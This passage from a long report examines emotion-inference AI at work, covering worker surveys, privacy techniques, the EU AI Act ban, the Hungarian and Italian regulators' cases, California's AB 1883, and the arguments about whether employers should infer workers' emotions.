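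The worker also needs to see the score, the recording behind it, the cut-off and any decision the score affected. The Institute for the Future of Work warns that emotion labels can shape people's prospects in ways that are "opaque, unchallengeable". If Dana saw only that her name was red, she wouldn't know which nine calls to ask about.

Evidence is harder to get. If the software labels Dana angry and she says she was calm, she has an obvious reason to deny it, and no test can establish what she felt. But she could tell a reviewer that a bad phone line may explain the score. The recording would reveal the bad line, and the phone company's log might confirm it. The employer could run the software on calls she made over a good line, or ask the customer how she came across. It could also adopt a rule that no score counts against an agent unless something else, such as a complaint, supports it.

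None of this would help Leila, because Tom's readings are true. She could object only that he had no business knowing how she felt or using it to set her pay, and an appeal process that checked accuracy would reject her complaint. Contesting a reading can even force a worker to give up more privacy. The pregnant healthcare worker could explain her feelings only by revealing something she had wanted to keep to herself.

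### Workers who expect benefits

*Data Subjects’ Perspectives on Emotion Artificial Intelligence Use in the Workplace* (Corvite, Roemmich and colleagues) analysed written answers from 395 American adults. A sample balanced to match the population by age, sex and race provided 289 of them. The researchers added another 106 participants who were people of colour, were transgender or non-binary, or had experienced mental illness. Participants first rated how comfortable they would be with 28 scenarios, which combined 14 purposes with two kinds of data (face images, or speech and text). They then described any benefits and risks in their own words.

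| What participants wrote about | Share of the 395 |
|---|---|
| No benefit to them | 32% |
| More support for, or awareness of, their wellbeing | 30.6% |
| Earlier detection of a health condition | 15.9% |
| Help with workload or performance | 15.4% |
| A safer workplace | 10.9% |
| Loss of privacy | 50.9% |
| Wrong readings that employers would believe | 36% |
| Unfair decisions about firing, pay or promotion | 33.4% |

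The hopes were often specific. One person thought a system might notice a relapse of obsessive-compulsive disorder before they did, so they could act sooner. Another hoped it would alert his employer when he was burnt out. A few (3%) thought it might reduce bias. But the expected benefits often depended on an employer responding with care, and the people who named benefits also had concerns.

Some of these benefits don't require a manager to see anything. The person worried about a relapse would need only a private alert that the employer never sees. The burnt-out employee does want his employer to know, but he might get the same help if the employer looked at his workload instead.

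The percentages may partly reflect the scenarios, which mentioned purposes such as diagnosing mental illness early and did not suggest any risks. Some participants may have repeated benefits they had just read about, as Corvite and colleagues acknowledge. Because the questions were open, the percentages show what came to people's minds, and someone who didn't mention privacy may still care about it. They also aren't estimates for American workers as a whole, because of the extra participants.

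These extra participants also make it hard to say who is most opposed. People from the groups the researchers deliberately added made up 71.7% of those who saw no benefit, but 82.6% of those who hoped for more support. Someone with a mental illness may benefit more from early help but also be harmed more if an employer finds out.

About 8% of participants said they would change how they behaved or felt to suit the software, and 3.5% said they would refuse it, for example by quitting. One disabled participant expected to spend "a massive amount of energy masking", even when alone in the office. Being watched causes this harm, so better accuracy wouldn't remove it. Andalibi makes the same argument in the University of Michigan School of Information's *Emotion-tracking AI on the job* (2024). Workers lose privacy and take on more emotional labour if the software works, and they still have to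 make an effort to avoid a bad reading if it doesn't.

Roemmich and Andalibi, in *Emotion Inferences in the Workplace and Healthcare*, analysed ratings of such scenarios by 300 people from a representative sample and 385 from minority groups. Although the scenarios assumed consent and confidentiality, the ratings were generally unfavourable. They varied a good deal with purpose, and participants were more positive about workplace safety and mental health support for whole groups than about medical diagnosis by an employer. The paper's introduction contradicts itself on whether participants objected more to the analysis of faces or of speech and text. Corvite and colleagues analysed written answers from the same survey, so the two papers don't independently confirm each other.

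### Showing managers less

*Towards Smart Workplaces (2025)* examined workplaces that would respond to a group's mood. Most participants were concerned about sharing personal details such as heart rate and mood, and preferred a system that gave only general information about the group's mood levels. They worried that a leader might see the details and judge them differently.

Differential privacy can help by adding random errors to the data. In a simple version, the software flips a virtual coin for each of 100 employees. On heads it passes on the true reading, and on tails it reports "unhappy" or "not unhappy" at random. If 30 employees are unhappy, about 40 will be reported as unhappy, 15 from heads and 25 from tails. A manager who knows the method can subtract the 25 and double the remaining 15 to estimate that 30 are unhappy. But an employee reported as unhappy has only a 56% chance of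 being unhappy, so the manager can't be confident about any one person.

Microsoft adopted differential privacy in its Viva platform after a privacy backlash, according to Roemmich and colleagues. Employees see their own wellbeing data on a personal dashboard, and managers get combined figures. But if the software added new random errors to each employee's data every week, the errors would gradually cancel out and reveal who was usually unhappy. Employees also have to trust that the company has set the system up as it claims, and those who don't will still guard their expressions.

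### Public opinion and what it leaves open

Opposition extends beyond the people in these studies. In a Pew Research Center survey of about 11,000 American adults in December 2022, about seven in ten opposed employers using face recognition to analyse workers' expressions. A more recent survey by Andalibi and Alexis Shore Ingber asked nearly 600 people in the United States about emotion AI in 11 settings, including the workplace and job interviews. According to the University of Michigan School of Information's *Feeling unheard* (2025), comfort was low in all 11, even in health care, which scored highest. People were somewhat more comfortable with software detecting happiness or surprise than other emotions.

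The university's summary is confusing about minorities. It reports that marginalised communities, including minorities and people with disabilities, were significantly less comfortable with emotion AI. But it also reports that people of colour were generally more comfortable with it than white people, except in settings such as public spaces and job interviews, so it doesn't support a simple claim that people of colour object more to emotion AI at work.

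The surveys measure what people expect, and most respondents probably had little experience of the software. The interviewees did have experience of it, but there were only six of them, and the researchers relied on their accounts of their employers' software. Together, the surveys and interviews make a good case that correct readings and constant monitoring can harm workers, but they don't show how often this happens. To find out, researchers could follow employees from before their employer introduced the software until a year afterwards, and compare them with employees at similar offices without it. To measure the harm from exposing workers' emotions to managers, they would also need the employer's records of pay and promotion decisions, including which managers had seen the readings.

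## What counts as banned emotion inference in law

Neither the European Union's ban on inferring workers' emotions nor California's makes an exception for accurate readings. Tom's device read Leila's grief, fear and anger without a mistake, but using it would still be illegal in the EU if it worked from her face, voice or pulse. From 1 January 2027, it should also be illegal in California, even if it worked only from her emails. The two bans cover different people and different kinds of data, so an employer can break one with a product that the other allows.

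### The EU ban and the reasons for it

The EU's AI Act, a 2024 regulation, bans a short list of AI uses. Article 5(1)(f) covers systems that "infer emotions of a natural person in the areas of workplace" and education. Under the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 5*, companies may not sell such systems or put them into service for that purpose, and employers may not use them, so both the vendor and its customer can be liable.

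The ban has applied since 2 February 2025, and the Act's rules on fines since August of that year. Article 99 sets the maximum at €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €2 billion could pay up to €140 million. For small and medium-sized companies, the maximum is the lower of the two figures, so a start-up with a turnover of €1 million could pay at most €70,000.

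The legislators gave their reasons in Recital 44. (Recitals are explanatory paragraphs at the start of an EU law, which courts use to interpret it.) They had "serious concerns about the scientific basis" of the technology, because people express emotions differently across cultures and situations, and even one person's expressions vary (ai-act-law.eu, *Recital 44 Risks and limits of emotion-recognising AI systems*). They listed its main shortcomings as limited reliability, a lack of specificity and limited generalisability, which are three of the four criteria in the 2019 review by Barrett and colleagues.

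According to the rest of the European Commission's *Recital 44*, these systems could lead to unfavourable treatment of individuals or whole groups because they are intrusive and employers have more power than workers. More accurate software would weaken the scientific objection but not this one.

### What the words of the ban cover

The main guide to the ban's details is *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, published in February 2025. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the ban means.

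Under Recital 18 of the Act, detecting an obvious expression, such as a smile, a frown or a raised voice, does not count as emotion recognition unless it is used to identify or infer an emotion. So an employer may use software to count how often a receptionist smiles, but not to conclude from the smiles that she is happy. The Act's definition of an emotion recognition system, in Article 3(39), covers "identifying or inferring" emotions, while the ban mentions only inferring. The European Commission considers both banned, so a vendor can't avoid the ban by arguing that its software only matches faces to stored examples.

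The ban applies only if the system infers an emotion. Recital 18 lists anger, shame, satisfaction and amusement among its examples, and excludes physical states such as pain and fatigue. The definition in Article 3(39) also mentions intentions, but the ban doesn't, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* concludes that inferring intentions seems to fall outside the ban. Software that predicts from an employee's voice that she will resign could therefore be lawful, unless it does so by first inferring that she is dissatisfied. If the software uses a neural network, an outsider would find it hard to tell whether it makes that inference.

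The hardest question is whether the ban covers only inferences from biometric data, which Article 5(1)(f) doesn't mention. *EU AI Act spotlight on emotional recognition systems in the workplace* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) points out that the ban never uses the defined term "emotion recognition system", which is limited to inferences from biometric data. The Commission reads the ban together with that definition and applies the same limit. A respectable argument against this reading is that the legislators could have written "biometric data" into the ban and didn't. But the concern about discrimination in Recital 44 is tied to systems that use biometric data, which supports the Commission's reading.

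The AI Act defines biometric data as personal data that result from technical processing of a person's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, also requires that the data allow or confirm the person's unique identification. A pulse reading from an office chair may not be enough to identify the person sitting in it, so it could fall outside the GDPR's definition but inside the AI Act's.

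Neither covers written words. The Commission treats sentiment analysis of text as lawful under the ban, but it treats the way somebody types as biometric. An employer may therefore infer frustration from what an employee types, but not from her typing rhythm. A vendor of call-centre software could use this gap by transcribing Dana's call, discarding the sound and scoring only the words. It could then argue that the inference used no biometric data.

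The Commission reads "workplace" broadly. The term covers virtual workspaces as well as offices, so monitoring an employee through a webcam at home counts. It also covers probation and recruitment, even though candidates don't yet work for the employer.

### Medical reasons, safety and the disputed allowance for training

The Act has exceptions for medical and safety reasons. Recital 44 limits them to systems sold "strictly" for those reasons and gives therapeutic use as an example. The Commission reads both exceptions narrowly. The medical exception doesn't cover general monitoring of stress at work or systems meant to detect burnout or depression among staff, which excludes some uses that workers in Corvite and colleagues' survey hoped for. The safety exception covers protecting life and health, so a shop can't use it to scan its cashiers' faces for signs of guilt.

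The guidelines also contain an exception that the Act does not. The Commission says that a call centre may not track its employees' emotions by webcam or voice, but may use emotion recognition purely for an employee's own training. The results must not reach anyone responsible for personnel or affect the employee's assessment, promotion or any other part of the working relationship. Dana could practise on recorded calls with a program that flagged when she sounded angry, as long as her supervisor never saw the results.

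Critics can fairly object that neither of the law's two exceptions covers training. The best defence is that Recital 44 is partly about the employer's power, which matters much less when the employer doesn't see the results. But the ban applies to inferring emotions at work, regardless of who sees the results. The allowance is also hard to police, because the employer can easily give supervisors access to them. A vendor that built its European business on this allowance would take a considerable legal risk.

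### Budapest Bank's nightly call analysis

The GDPR applied to emotion inference before the AI Act existed, and it still does. Hungary's data protection authority used it against Budapest Bank on 8 February 2022. The authority's English summary appears in *Data protection issues arising in connection with the use of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), a page from the European Data Protection Board, which brings together Europe's data regulators. The bank recorded every customer service call. Each night, software searched the new recordings for keywords, guessed the customers' emotional state, and ranked the customers by how likely they were to be dissatisfied or angry. Employees used the ranking to decide whom to call back. The system kept the results for 45 days.

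The bank did not tell customers about the analysis or give them a way to object to it. It said that an explanation would have made the introduction to calls too long, according to Lewis Silkin's *Budapest Bank stung with fine for carrying out emotional AI analysis incorrectly* (2022). The bank's impact assessment had found a high risk to people's rights, but the bank had not put its written safeguards into practice. The authority fined the bank 250 million forints, about €650,000, and ordered it to stop processing customers' emotional states. The bank could continue the rest of the analysis only if it complied with the GDPR.

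The software also affected staff, although the English summary describes only the customers. CMS's *Hungary data authority issues heavy fine for the use of AI* reports that the bank used the results to rate the quality of employees' work. Lewis Silkin adds that the bank analysed employees' voices to measure performance, without a system of protections for them. The authority told the bank to limit its processing of employees' data to what was necessary and to inform employees properly.

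DLA Piper's *What we can learn from the case* (2022) reports that the authority also found the tool inefficient at predicting emotions accurately, and considered that such tools could be justified only in rare situations, such as some treatment of patients. Accuracy matters under the GDPR because an employer that relies on its "legitimate interests" has to weigh them against the rights of the people affected, and a tool that can't identify angry customers does little to serve those interests.

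Lewis Silkin also questions the authority's treatment of the ranking as automated decision-making, even though employees reviewed the calls before contacting anyone. The special protection in Article 22 of the GDPR covers decisions based "solely" on automated processing. If other regulators took the Hungarian view, a supervisor's glance at Dana's red name before booking a coaching session wouldn't exempt the decision from Article 22. But the English summary doesn't list Article 22 among the provisions the bank infringed, so the Hungarian decision is weak authority for that view.

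### Italy's warning to Myndoor

Myndoor, a company near Milan, sells a plug-in that analyses what employees write in Slack and Teams, estimates their stress and offers suggestions. Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, began investigating after press reports that public bodies were using the plug-in, and inspected the company on 3 and 4 June 2025. The case raised the question of whether an employer can buy such a tool for its staff without learning what they feel. Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 14 maggio 2026* (2026) sets out the authority's findings.

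The employer pays, but each employee decides whether to switch the plug-in on, and the employer can't see the messages or an individual's results. The Garante accepted this arrangement and compared it to an employer buying health insurance or counselling for its staff. It was concerned about an optional weekly report on the average stress of employees who used the plug-in. Myndoor generated the report only when at least ten were active, and only one customer had ever received it. That customer had no other information that could identify anyone, so the Garante found no violation and imposed no fine.

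The Garante still warned Myndoor that future reports could break data protection law, because it couldn't rule out that an employer might identify individual employees. A minimum of ten people gives only modest protection. For example, ten employees might have an average stress score of 4.0 out of 10, which rises to 4.5 the week a new colleague switches the plug-in on. If nobody else's score has changed, the newcomer's is 9.5. The Garante told Myndoor to prevent employers from learning anything about users, even indirectly through the report.

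The warning rests mainly on Italian employment law, which the country's privacy code incorporates. A 1970 statute makes it a crime for employers to collect information about workers that isn't relevant to the job. The Garante decided that an employee's emotional state, including stress, isn't relevant. It also held that an employer can't justify the analysis as preventive medicine, because that is the occupational physician's responsibility.

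The Garante also cited the AI Act's ban, but it didn't discuss whether chat messages are biometric data. On the Commission's reading they aren't, so the ban would not apply to Myndoor. The Garante's conclusion would still hold, because the Italian rules on relevance don't depend on the kind of data. An employer in Milan therefore can't rely on the AI Act's gap for text, although one in a country without a similar statute might. The Garante didn't need to decide whether the software measures stress correctly, and it expressly left that question aside.

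### What California enacted

California's AB 1883 began as a much broader bill about workplace surveillance. Assembly member Isaac Bryan introduced it and the California Labor Federation sponsored it, according to a state Assembly analysis. The Assembly agreed to the Senate's final changes on 30 August 2026 by 56 votes to 8, and the governor signed the bill on 30 September.

*AB 1883* (GovBuddy, 2026) gives the enacted text, which bars employers from using "a workplace surveillance tool that uses artificial intelligence on employees" to recognise, infer or predict "an individual's emotional state", or to collect neural data. A surveillance tool is any system that collects data about employees, including their communications and behaviour, by means other than a person watching them. Neural data come from measuring the activity of the brain or nerves, so the law covers headbands and earbuds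 that record brain waves, even if they report only attention. The law doesn't define "emotional state".

The broad definition of an employer includes state and local government, labour contractors and the companies that hire through them, and anyone who controls wages, hours or working conditions through an agent. It does not cover vendors as such, so a company may still sell emotion-inference software in California, whereas the EU ban also applies to sales.

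CalMatters' *AB 1883* (2026) reproduces the successive versions of the bill. The main changes were these:

| | Earlier drafts | Enacted law |
|---|---|---|
| People protected | Employees and independent contractors | Employees |
| Inferences banned | Emotional state, protected characteristics such as disability, protected activity, and inferences from gait | Emotional state |
| Face recognition | Only for unlocking devices or secure areas; later, not for firing or discipline | No rule |
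| Who can sue | The state's Labor Commissioner, public prosecutors and workers | The commissioner and public prosecutors |
| Penalty | At first, up to $500 per employee for each violation | Up to $500 for each violation |
| Safety tools | Allowed if their AI made no inferences about emotion | Allowed "to ensure safety" |

Many of the cuts to the bill came late. California State Assembly's *AB 1883* (2026), a summary of the bill as it stood on 18 May, still lists the rules on gait, protected activity and face recognition. The California Hospital Association's *Bill Tracker* records that the bill's own author removed workers' right to sue through amendments in the Senate Appropriations Committee. The hospitals belonged to a coalition that opposed the bill.

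One amendment broadened the ban on emotion inference. The first draft defined emotion recognition technology as AI that analyses biometric data and physical state, such as facial expressions, vocal intonation and heart rate. Legislators deleted this definition and kept a ban on inferring emotional state that does not limit the type of data used. The first draft would not have covered analysing an employee's emails for anger, but the law appears to ban it.

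Another change narrowed the ban. A later draft banned tools "capable of" inferring emotions, while the enacted law bans using a tool for that purpose. Under that draft, a call centre could have broken the law by running a platform with an emotion feature that nobody had switched on.

### How California will enforce the ban

The Labor Commissioner may investigate and issue citations, and the commissioner or a public prosecutor may sue for punitive damages, legal fees and an order to stop the surveillance. The final version says the commissioner "may" enforce the law, where an earlier draft said "shall", so workers depend on one of these officials choosing to act. The text still lists "an employee" among those who may recover a penalty, which looks like a leftover from the drafts that let workers sue. Lawyers may well argue that this wording lets employees sue, perhaps through the separate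 California statute that allows them to seek some labour-law penalties on the state's behalf.

The total penalty under the $500 maximum depends on what counts as one violation. Suppose a call centre with 200 agents scores every call for anger for 20 working days, and each agent takes 33 calls a day. The maximum penalty is $500 if the whole programme is one violation, $100,000 if each agent is a separate violation, and $66 million if each call is. The deletion of "per employee" doesn't settle which of these the legislators wanted.

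Illinois has already argued over how to count violations of its biometric privacy law. In 2023 the state's supreme court ruled that each scan of a worker's fingerprint was a separate violation. The burger chain White Castle, the defendant in the case, estimated that it could owe more than $17 billion. The legislature changed the law the next year so that each person could recover damages only once.

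AB 1883 exempts work on aircraft, space, defence and national security, but only where a federal law, regulation or contract makes the surveillance reasonably necessary. The more important exception, for safety, is poorly worded. The ban does not stop an employer from using a tool "to ensure safety, or otherwise if it does not meet the specifications" of the ban. This could mean that an employer with a genuine safety purpose may infer emotions, or it could merely confirm that safety tools are lawful when they don't infer emotions.

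The legislative history favours the first reading, because legislators deleted words that denied the exception to AI that infers emotion. The official summary of one later draft also described safety uses as exempt. But the summary of the enacted version does not, so an employer can't be confident of winning on this point.

The law sets no start date, so it takes effect on 1 January 2027. California laws generally take effect on 1 January of the following year unless they specify otherwise, according to *California Closes Legislative Session with Significant AI and Privacy Developments*.

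### Five cases under both laws

The answers below are predictions, because no court has interpreted AB 1883 and the EU answers follow the Commission's guidelines. They cover only the two bans, and other laws may forbid what a ban allows.

| System | EU ban | California ban |
|---|---|---|
| Camera that detects drowsy drivers | Outside | Outside |
| Alarm for raised voices | Outside if it only detects loudness | Outside if it only detects loudness |
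| Stress tool that reads employees' chat | Outside | Probably inside |
| Software that scores callers' emotions and also hears agents | Inside if it scores the agents | Inside if it scores the agents, and possibly if it scores only callers |
| Video interview that scores an applicant's expressions | Inside | Outside, unless the applicant already works there |

The driver camera is the easiest case, because Recital 18 excludes detecting fatigue in professional drivers from emotion recognition. California has no such exclusion, but few people would call drowsiness an emotional state, and the camera serves safety anyway. But a helmet that detects drowsiness from brain waves collects neural data, so its legality in California would depend on the unclear safety exception. In the EU it would still be outside the ban, because it infers fatigue. If the camera also labelled drivers "angry", an employer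 in either place would have to show that it needed the label to prevent accidents. Using the label in performance reviews would undermine that argument.

A hospital reception desk might have an alarm that alerts a guard whenever anybody's voice exceeds a set loudness. The alarm measures sound, and a simple loudness meter may not be AI at all. The hospital would have a legal problem if it bought a more advanced version that reported "anger" and logged which nurse had caused the alert. It could cite safety as the reason for sending the guard, but hardly for keeping a record of the nurse's anger.

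The two laws differ most on Myndoor's chat plug-in. On the Commission's reading, the EU ban doesn't cover it because it works from words, whereas California's ban covers any data. Stress is probably an emotional state under California's law, although a vendor could describe it as medical or physical. The law makes no exception for employees who agree to the analysis. It is unclear whether an employer "uses" a tool on its employees when it pays for the service but never sees the results. An employer that receives a weekly report has a much weaker defence.

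The Commission accepts that a call centre may detect anger in its customers' voices, for example to help staff deal with them. Software aimed at customers may also score staff, depending on how calls are recorded. Dana's phone system keeps each speaker on a separate channel, so an insurer could analyse only the caller's. If both speakers share one channel, the software has to work out who is talking and will sometimes score an agent by mistake. An employer that wants to stay within either law needs to prevent this, or at least discard agents' scores before anyone sees them.

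Software that scores only callers' emotions can still affect agents, as with the NICE module that sets pay partly by customer satisfaction. The EU ban seems not to cover this, because the software infers customers' emotions. California's wording might cover it, because it prohibits using a tool "on employees" to infer "an individual's" emotional state, and the individual doesn't have to be the employee. Agents could argue that a system that rates them by their callers' anger is used on them. The employer would answer that the legislators were concerned with workers' feelings, and a court could easily agree.

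The results for the applicant's video interview are the reverse of those for the chat tool. In the EU, software may not infer enthusiasm or anxiety from a candidate's face or voice. A vendor might avoid the ban by scoring only the transcript, or by scoring personality instead of emotion, but the Act separately treats AI used to select job applicants as high-risk. California's AB 1883 protects employees, whom it defines as persons employed by an employer. It would not protect Joan, who lost her chance at the travel agency because she frowned, though it would protect an employee who took the same interview for a promotion. The first draft defined "employment-related decision" to include hiring, but its ban never used the term, so no version of the bill seems to have covered outside applicants.

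### Other laws and enforcement so far

California applicants have some protection under state civil rights regulations, which have applied anti-discrimination law to automated hiring tools since October 2025. Under the regulations, systems that analyse tone of voice or facial expressions may discriminate on grounds such as race or disability, and an employer may have to offer an alternative. An applicant whose face the software misread would still have to connect the error to a protected characteristic. In 2026 the legislature also passed SB 947, a bill to stop employers from relying solely on automated systems when they discipline or dismiss people, whether or not those systems score emotion.

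Other American rules mostly require notice, consent or testing. Since 2020, Illinois has required employers that use AI to analyse video interviews to tell applicants, explain how the AI works, get their consent, and delete a video within 30 days if the applicant asks. Maryland requires a signed waiver before an employer uses face recognition in an interview. New York City requires an annual audit of automated hiring tools for bias by sex, race and ethnicity, so an auditor could miss a tool that marks down people with facial palsy. None of these rules forbids employers to infer emotions. The Massachusetts ban on lie-detector tests could forbid some interviews in which AI infers emotions, but the CVS suit ended without a ruling on that point.

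Britain has no specific ban either, but employers there must comply with general data protection and equality law. In October 2022 the Information Commissioner's Office, the British data regulator, warned organisations against relying on emotion analysis, which it considered immature and likely to discriminate. The warning can influence cautious employers, but an employer that ignores it breaks the law only if its system breaches those general laws.

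The EU's 2024 directive on platform work goes further than the AI Act for people who get work through apps, such as couriers and drivers. It bans platforms from using automated systems to process any personal data about a worker's emotional or psychological state, so it covers chat messages as well as voices. The ban applies from the start of recruitment and protects the self-employed, whom California dropped from AB 1883. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law.

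The Future of Privacy Forum notes that the AI Act's rules for high-risk AI cover emotion recognition systems that the Act doesn't ban, such as software that scores callers' voices. In November 2025, the Commission proposed postponing these rules as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus, but it did not propose relaxing the ban on emotion inference at work. Parliament and the member states reached a deal on the AI part of the package on 7 May 2026, according to a memorandum to the Italian Camera dei deputati (2026).

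The same memorandum describes a dispute over when developers may process sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity or health, to reduce bias in their systems. The package would let them do so, but Europe's data protection bodies recommended allowing it only where the risk of discrimination is serious enough to justify it. Under that limit, a vendor would need to make the case that the risk is serious enough before collecting diagnoses to test whether its software misreads autistic people.

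No authority appears to have published a fine under the AI Act's workplace ban by early December 2026. This may be partly because some countries were slow to give their authorities the necessary powers. In July 2026 the Italian government was still asking for an opinion on a draft decree about those powers (Garante Privacy, 2026). Violations are also hard to detect. Inspectors examined Myndoor because of press reports, and the Hungarian authority came across Budapest Bank's software during a different investigation. An employer that quietly switches on emotion scoring in its call-centre platform is much harder for a regulator to detect, unless an employee finds out and complains.

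## Whether employers should infer emotions at all

The EU's legislators banned emotion inference at work partly because they doubted the science and partly because employers have power over workers. These reasons support different rules, though campaigners often treat them as one. If error were the only problem, employers could start using the software once it improved, but better accuracy wouldn't limit what employers can do with the knowledge.

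### Who wants a ban and who doesn't

EPIC took the strictest position, asking the Dutch regulator for a ban in every setting, including schools and public places, with no exceptions for medicine or safety. In June 2021, while the AI Act was still a draft, the European Data Protection Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor issued a joint opinion calling for a general ban on inferring emotions, with exceptions for certain uses such as health care. Legislators limited the ban to work and education.

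Andalibi, writing in Interactions, wants the United States to follow the EU and then go further, for example by covering health care. She also wants the law to treat emotion data as sensitive even when nobody can trace it to a particular person.

The California Labor Federation, which sponsored AB 1883, gives both kinds of reason in a letter quoted in an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. It warns that the tools may be unreliable and biased. It also objects that brain-wave data could reveal to employers opinions and feelings that workers "have not chosen to share".

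Two coalitions opposed the bill, one of businesses and one of local governments. The business coalition, which includes TechNet and the California Grocers Association, argued that a blanket ban would prohibit legitimate uses, but it accepted that some tools need guardrails. The local governments feared that courts would read the bill as banning security cameras and key fobs. In a later letter, which CalMatters reproduces, they added that public employees can already bargain collectively and have a right to due process before they lose their jobs.

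Some researchers would allow limited use. Christopher To, a management scholar at Rutgers, would let software flag messages that might show bullying if a person then judges the case. Ifländer and colleagues call for safety frameworks that also cover harms that build up over months. Vendors tend to defend particular products. Cogito presents its prompts as coaching, and Myndoor does not show employers individual results.

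### The argument from error

The argument has five premises:

1. Software often misreads individual workers.
2. It misreads some groups more often than others.
3. Employers act on the readings.
4. Workers can't readily contest them.
5. No benefit justifies the harm that follows.

If all five premises are true, employers should not use software to infer what individual workers feel. The evidence for the first two is strong, at least for the products and models that researchers have tested. But there is a serious objection to each one of the five.

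**Managers misread people too.** An interviewer may mistake a frown for bad temper, and nobody can audit a gut feeling. In the tests on acted voices, people did no better than the best model. Error alone is therefore not enough reason to reject the software, because by that standard employers would also have to stop interviewing people. Critics have to argue that decisions are worse with the software than without it.

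One reason to think so is that software can repeat the same mistake at many companies. Suppose Joan, the applicant who frowns while she thinks, applies to ten travel agencies, and interviewers and software each misread 30% of applicants. If ten interviewers make their mistakes independently, the chance that all ten misread her is about six in a million. If the ten agencies use the same software, and it reads her the same way every time, the chance is 30%. The average applicant is misread three times in either case, but the software misreads the same 30% of applicants at every agency. Real interviewers share some prejudices, and software won't score ten recordings identically, so the true difference is smaller.

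The software usually adds to the manager's judgement instead of replacing it. A second opinion improves a decision if the two opinions tend to be wrong in different ways. Software trained on people's labels will repeat many of their mistakes, so it adds less than an independent opinion would. The best test would compare managers' decisions with and without the software, and check both against what workers say they felt. Neither EPIC nor the California coalitions cite such a comparison.

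Emotion recognition may become more accurate, as it already has at judging how a face looks. EPIC writes that it "will never be able to meet its claims", which goes further than the 2019 review by Barrett and colleagues that EPIC relies on. That review left open the possibility that software might infer feelings if it had enough information about the person and the situation.

Employers can reduce errors in inferring emotions by collecting more context, but only by watching people more closely. To tell whether a job candidate's frown shows anger or concentration, software would need data on how she usually looks, what the interviewer just asked and perhaps how her morning has gone.

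**Bias can be tested and reduced.** This is an advantage of AI over human managers, who can't be tested on a thousand matched recordings. If a vendor showed that its product made equally few mistakes for every group in a given workplace, the second premise would be false of that product. But some groups are too small to test, such as the two employees with Parkinson's disease in a firm of 200.

Ifländer and colleagues describe a further harm, which other scholars call "emotional injustice". When a system keeps misreading a group's feelings in the same way, people in that group may start to censor what they express. A Black employee whom software often labels as angry might stop raising objections in meetings, even if no single label ever harmed her. This mechanism is plausible, but they propose it as part of a theory and do not measure how often it happens at work.

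**Employers can keep emotion readings out of decisions.** The business coalition suggested rules on when a tool's results may count against an employee. A company could adopt such rules today, and some call centres use their scores only for coaching.

Critics reply that data collected for one purpose tends to be used for others. One of the committee's examples is the SmartCap, a headband that measures brain waves to warn miners and drivers that they are getting tired. Its maker markets it as a safety device, but also tells employers that they own the data and can use its software for reporting and monitoring. EPIC cites a report in which the Center for Democracy and Technology found that software for monitoring pupils led more to discipline than to safety. These examples make the worry reasonable, but neither involves ratings of workers' emotions, so they don't show that misuse is inevitable.

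Workers can contest an emotion score from software more easily than a manager's hunch. A manager who finds an employee cold leaves no evidence, but software leaves a score and a recording. If employers had to show workers both, the software might even make ratings fairer.

Reviewing every disputed flag would be expensive. One detector for hostile calls wrongly flags 95 calls in every 1,000. In a centre where 200 agents each take 33 calls a day, it would produce about 627 false flags daily. If agents disputed all of them and each review took 20 minutes, the centre would need about 26 people working full time on appeals. Few employers would pay for that. They could avoid the cost by leaving the flags out of agents' ratings, as critics want.

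### The uses that employers defend

The fifth premise, that no benefit justifies the harm, is the hardest to assess in general terms, so it helps to look at the uses that employers say they need. The business coalition listed six in April 2026. At the time, the bill restricted face and gait recognition as well as emotion inference, so the coalition did not mean all six as examples of emotion inference.

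| Use on the coalition's list | Does it require inferring emotion? |
|---|---|
| Finding out who is on the premises in an emergency | No |
| Detecting shouting or calls for help | No, unless the tool reports "aggression" |
| Detecting unsafe driving | No |
| Analysing how employees walk, to organise a warehouse | No |
| Spotting theft, missing persons or suspicious people | Only if it treats nervousness as suspicious |
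| Flagging inappropriate behaviour towards customers | Not for insults, but perhaps for tone of voice |

By July the bill's author had agreed to narrow it to emotional state and neural data. The coalition's list, as CalMatters reproduces it, had shrunk to four uses. It no longer mentioned emergencies or shouting but still included analyzing how warehouse employees walk, which has nothing to do with emotion.

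Driving is the most persuasive item on the list and was prominent in the debate. Rosanes (2026), in *California targets AI emotion recognition in the workplace*, reports that employment lawyer Danielle Ochs gave tools for detecting distracted or tired drivers as an example of what opponents wanted to protect. But a camera can detect closed eyes without judging how the driver feels. EPIC points to other methods, including limits on driving hours, compulsory breaks, and sensors that detect swerving or changes in steering. The best-known safety case is therefore a good reason to word a ban carefully but gives little reason to allow emotion inference.

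A tool that detects shouting can be useful, but labelling the sound as an emotion can make the tool worse. EPIC describes a 2019 investigation by the news organisation ProPublica into an "aggression detector" that American schools had bought. Its developers had trained it in a Dutch pub district, and cheering, loud laughter and coughing set it off. A plain loudness alarm would also react to cheering, but its alert to a guard wouldn't label anyone as aggressive.

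Oakland Privacy, a campaign group that supported AB 1883, predicted that business groups would offer convincing "edge case applications", and that employers could manage all of them just as well by other means. That is true of most of the applications listed, but not all. The detector for hostile calls, for example, helps a supervisor choose which recordings to play first, even though most of its flags are wrong.

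Other benefits do not depend on emotion inference. Andalibi notes in Interactions that the only thing the 14 job-seekers her group interviewed appreciated about AI-scored interviews was being able to record their answers remotely and when it suited them. An employer can offer that without any AI. On well-being, she points out that software that detects stress does not fix the understaffing or bad management that may be causing it.

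The argument from error is therefore a strong reason not to use today's software in hiring, pay and discipline. It is a weaker reason not to use a tool that only helps a person decide where to look, and it can't justify a permanent ban, because its first two premises may one day be false.

### The argument from privacy and power

The second argument never mentions mistakes, so it applies even to the perfect device that showed Tom what Leila felt:

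1. Workers are entitled to decide who learns what they feel.
2. An employer that learns it can use it against them without their knowing.
3. Workers can't freely refuse.
4. Being read all day changes how people behave and perhaps what they feel.
5. The employer's interests don't outweigh these losses.

Good managers notice how their workers feel. If a manager saw an employee crying and offered her the afternoon off, most people would call him considerate. It is fair to ask why employers should be forbidden to use AI to detect what a kind colleague would notice.

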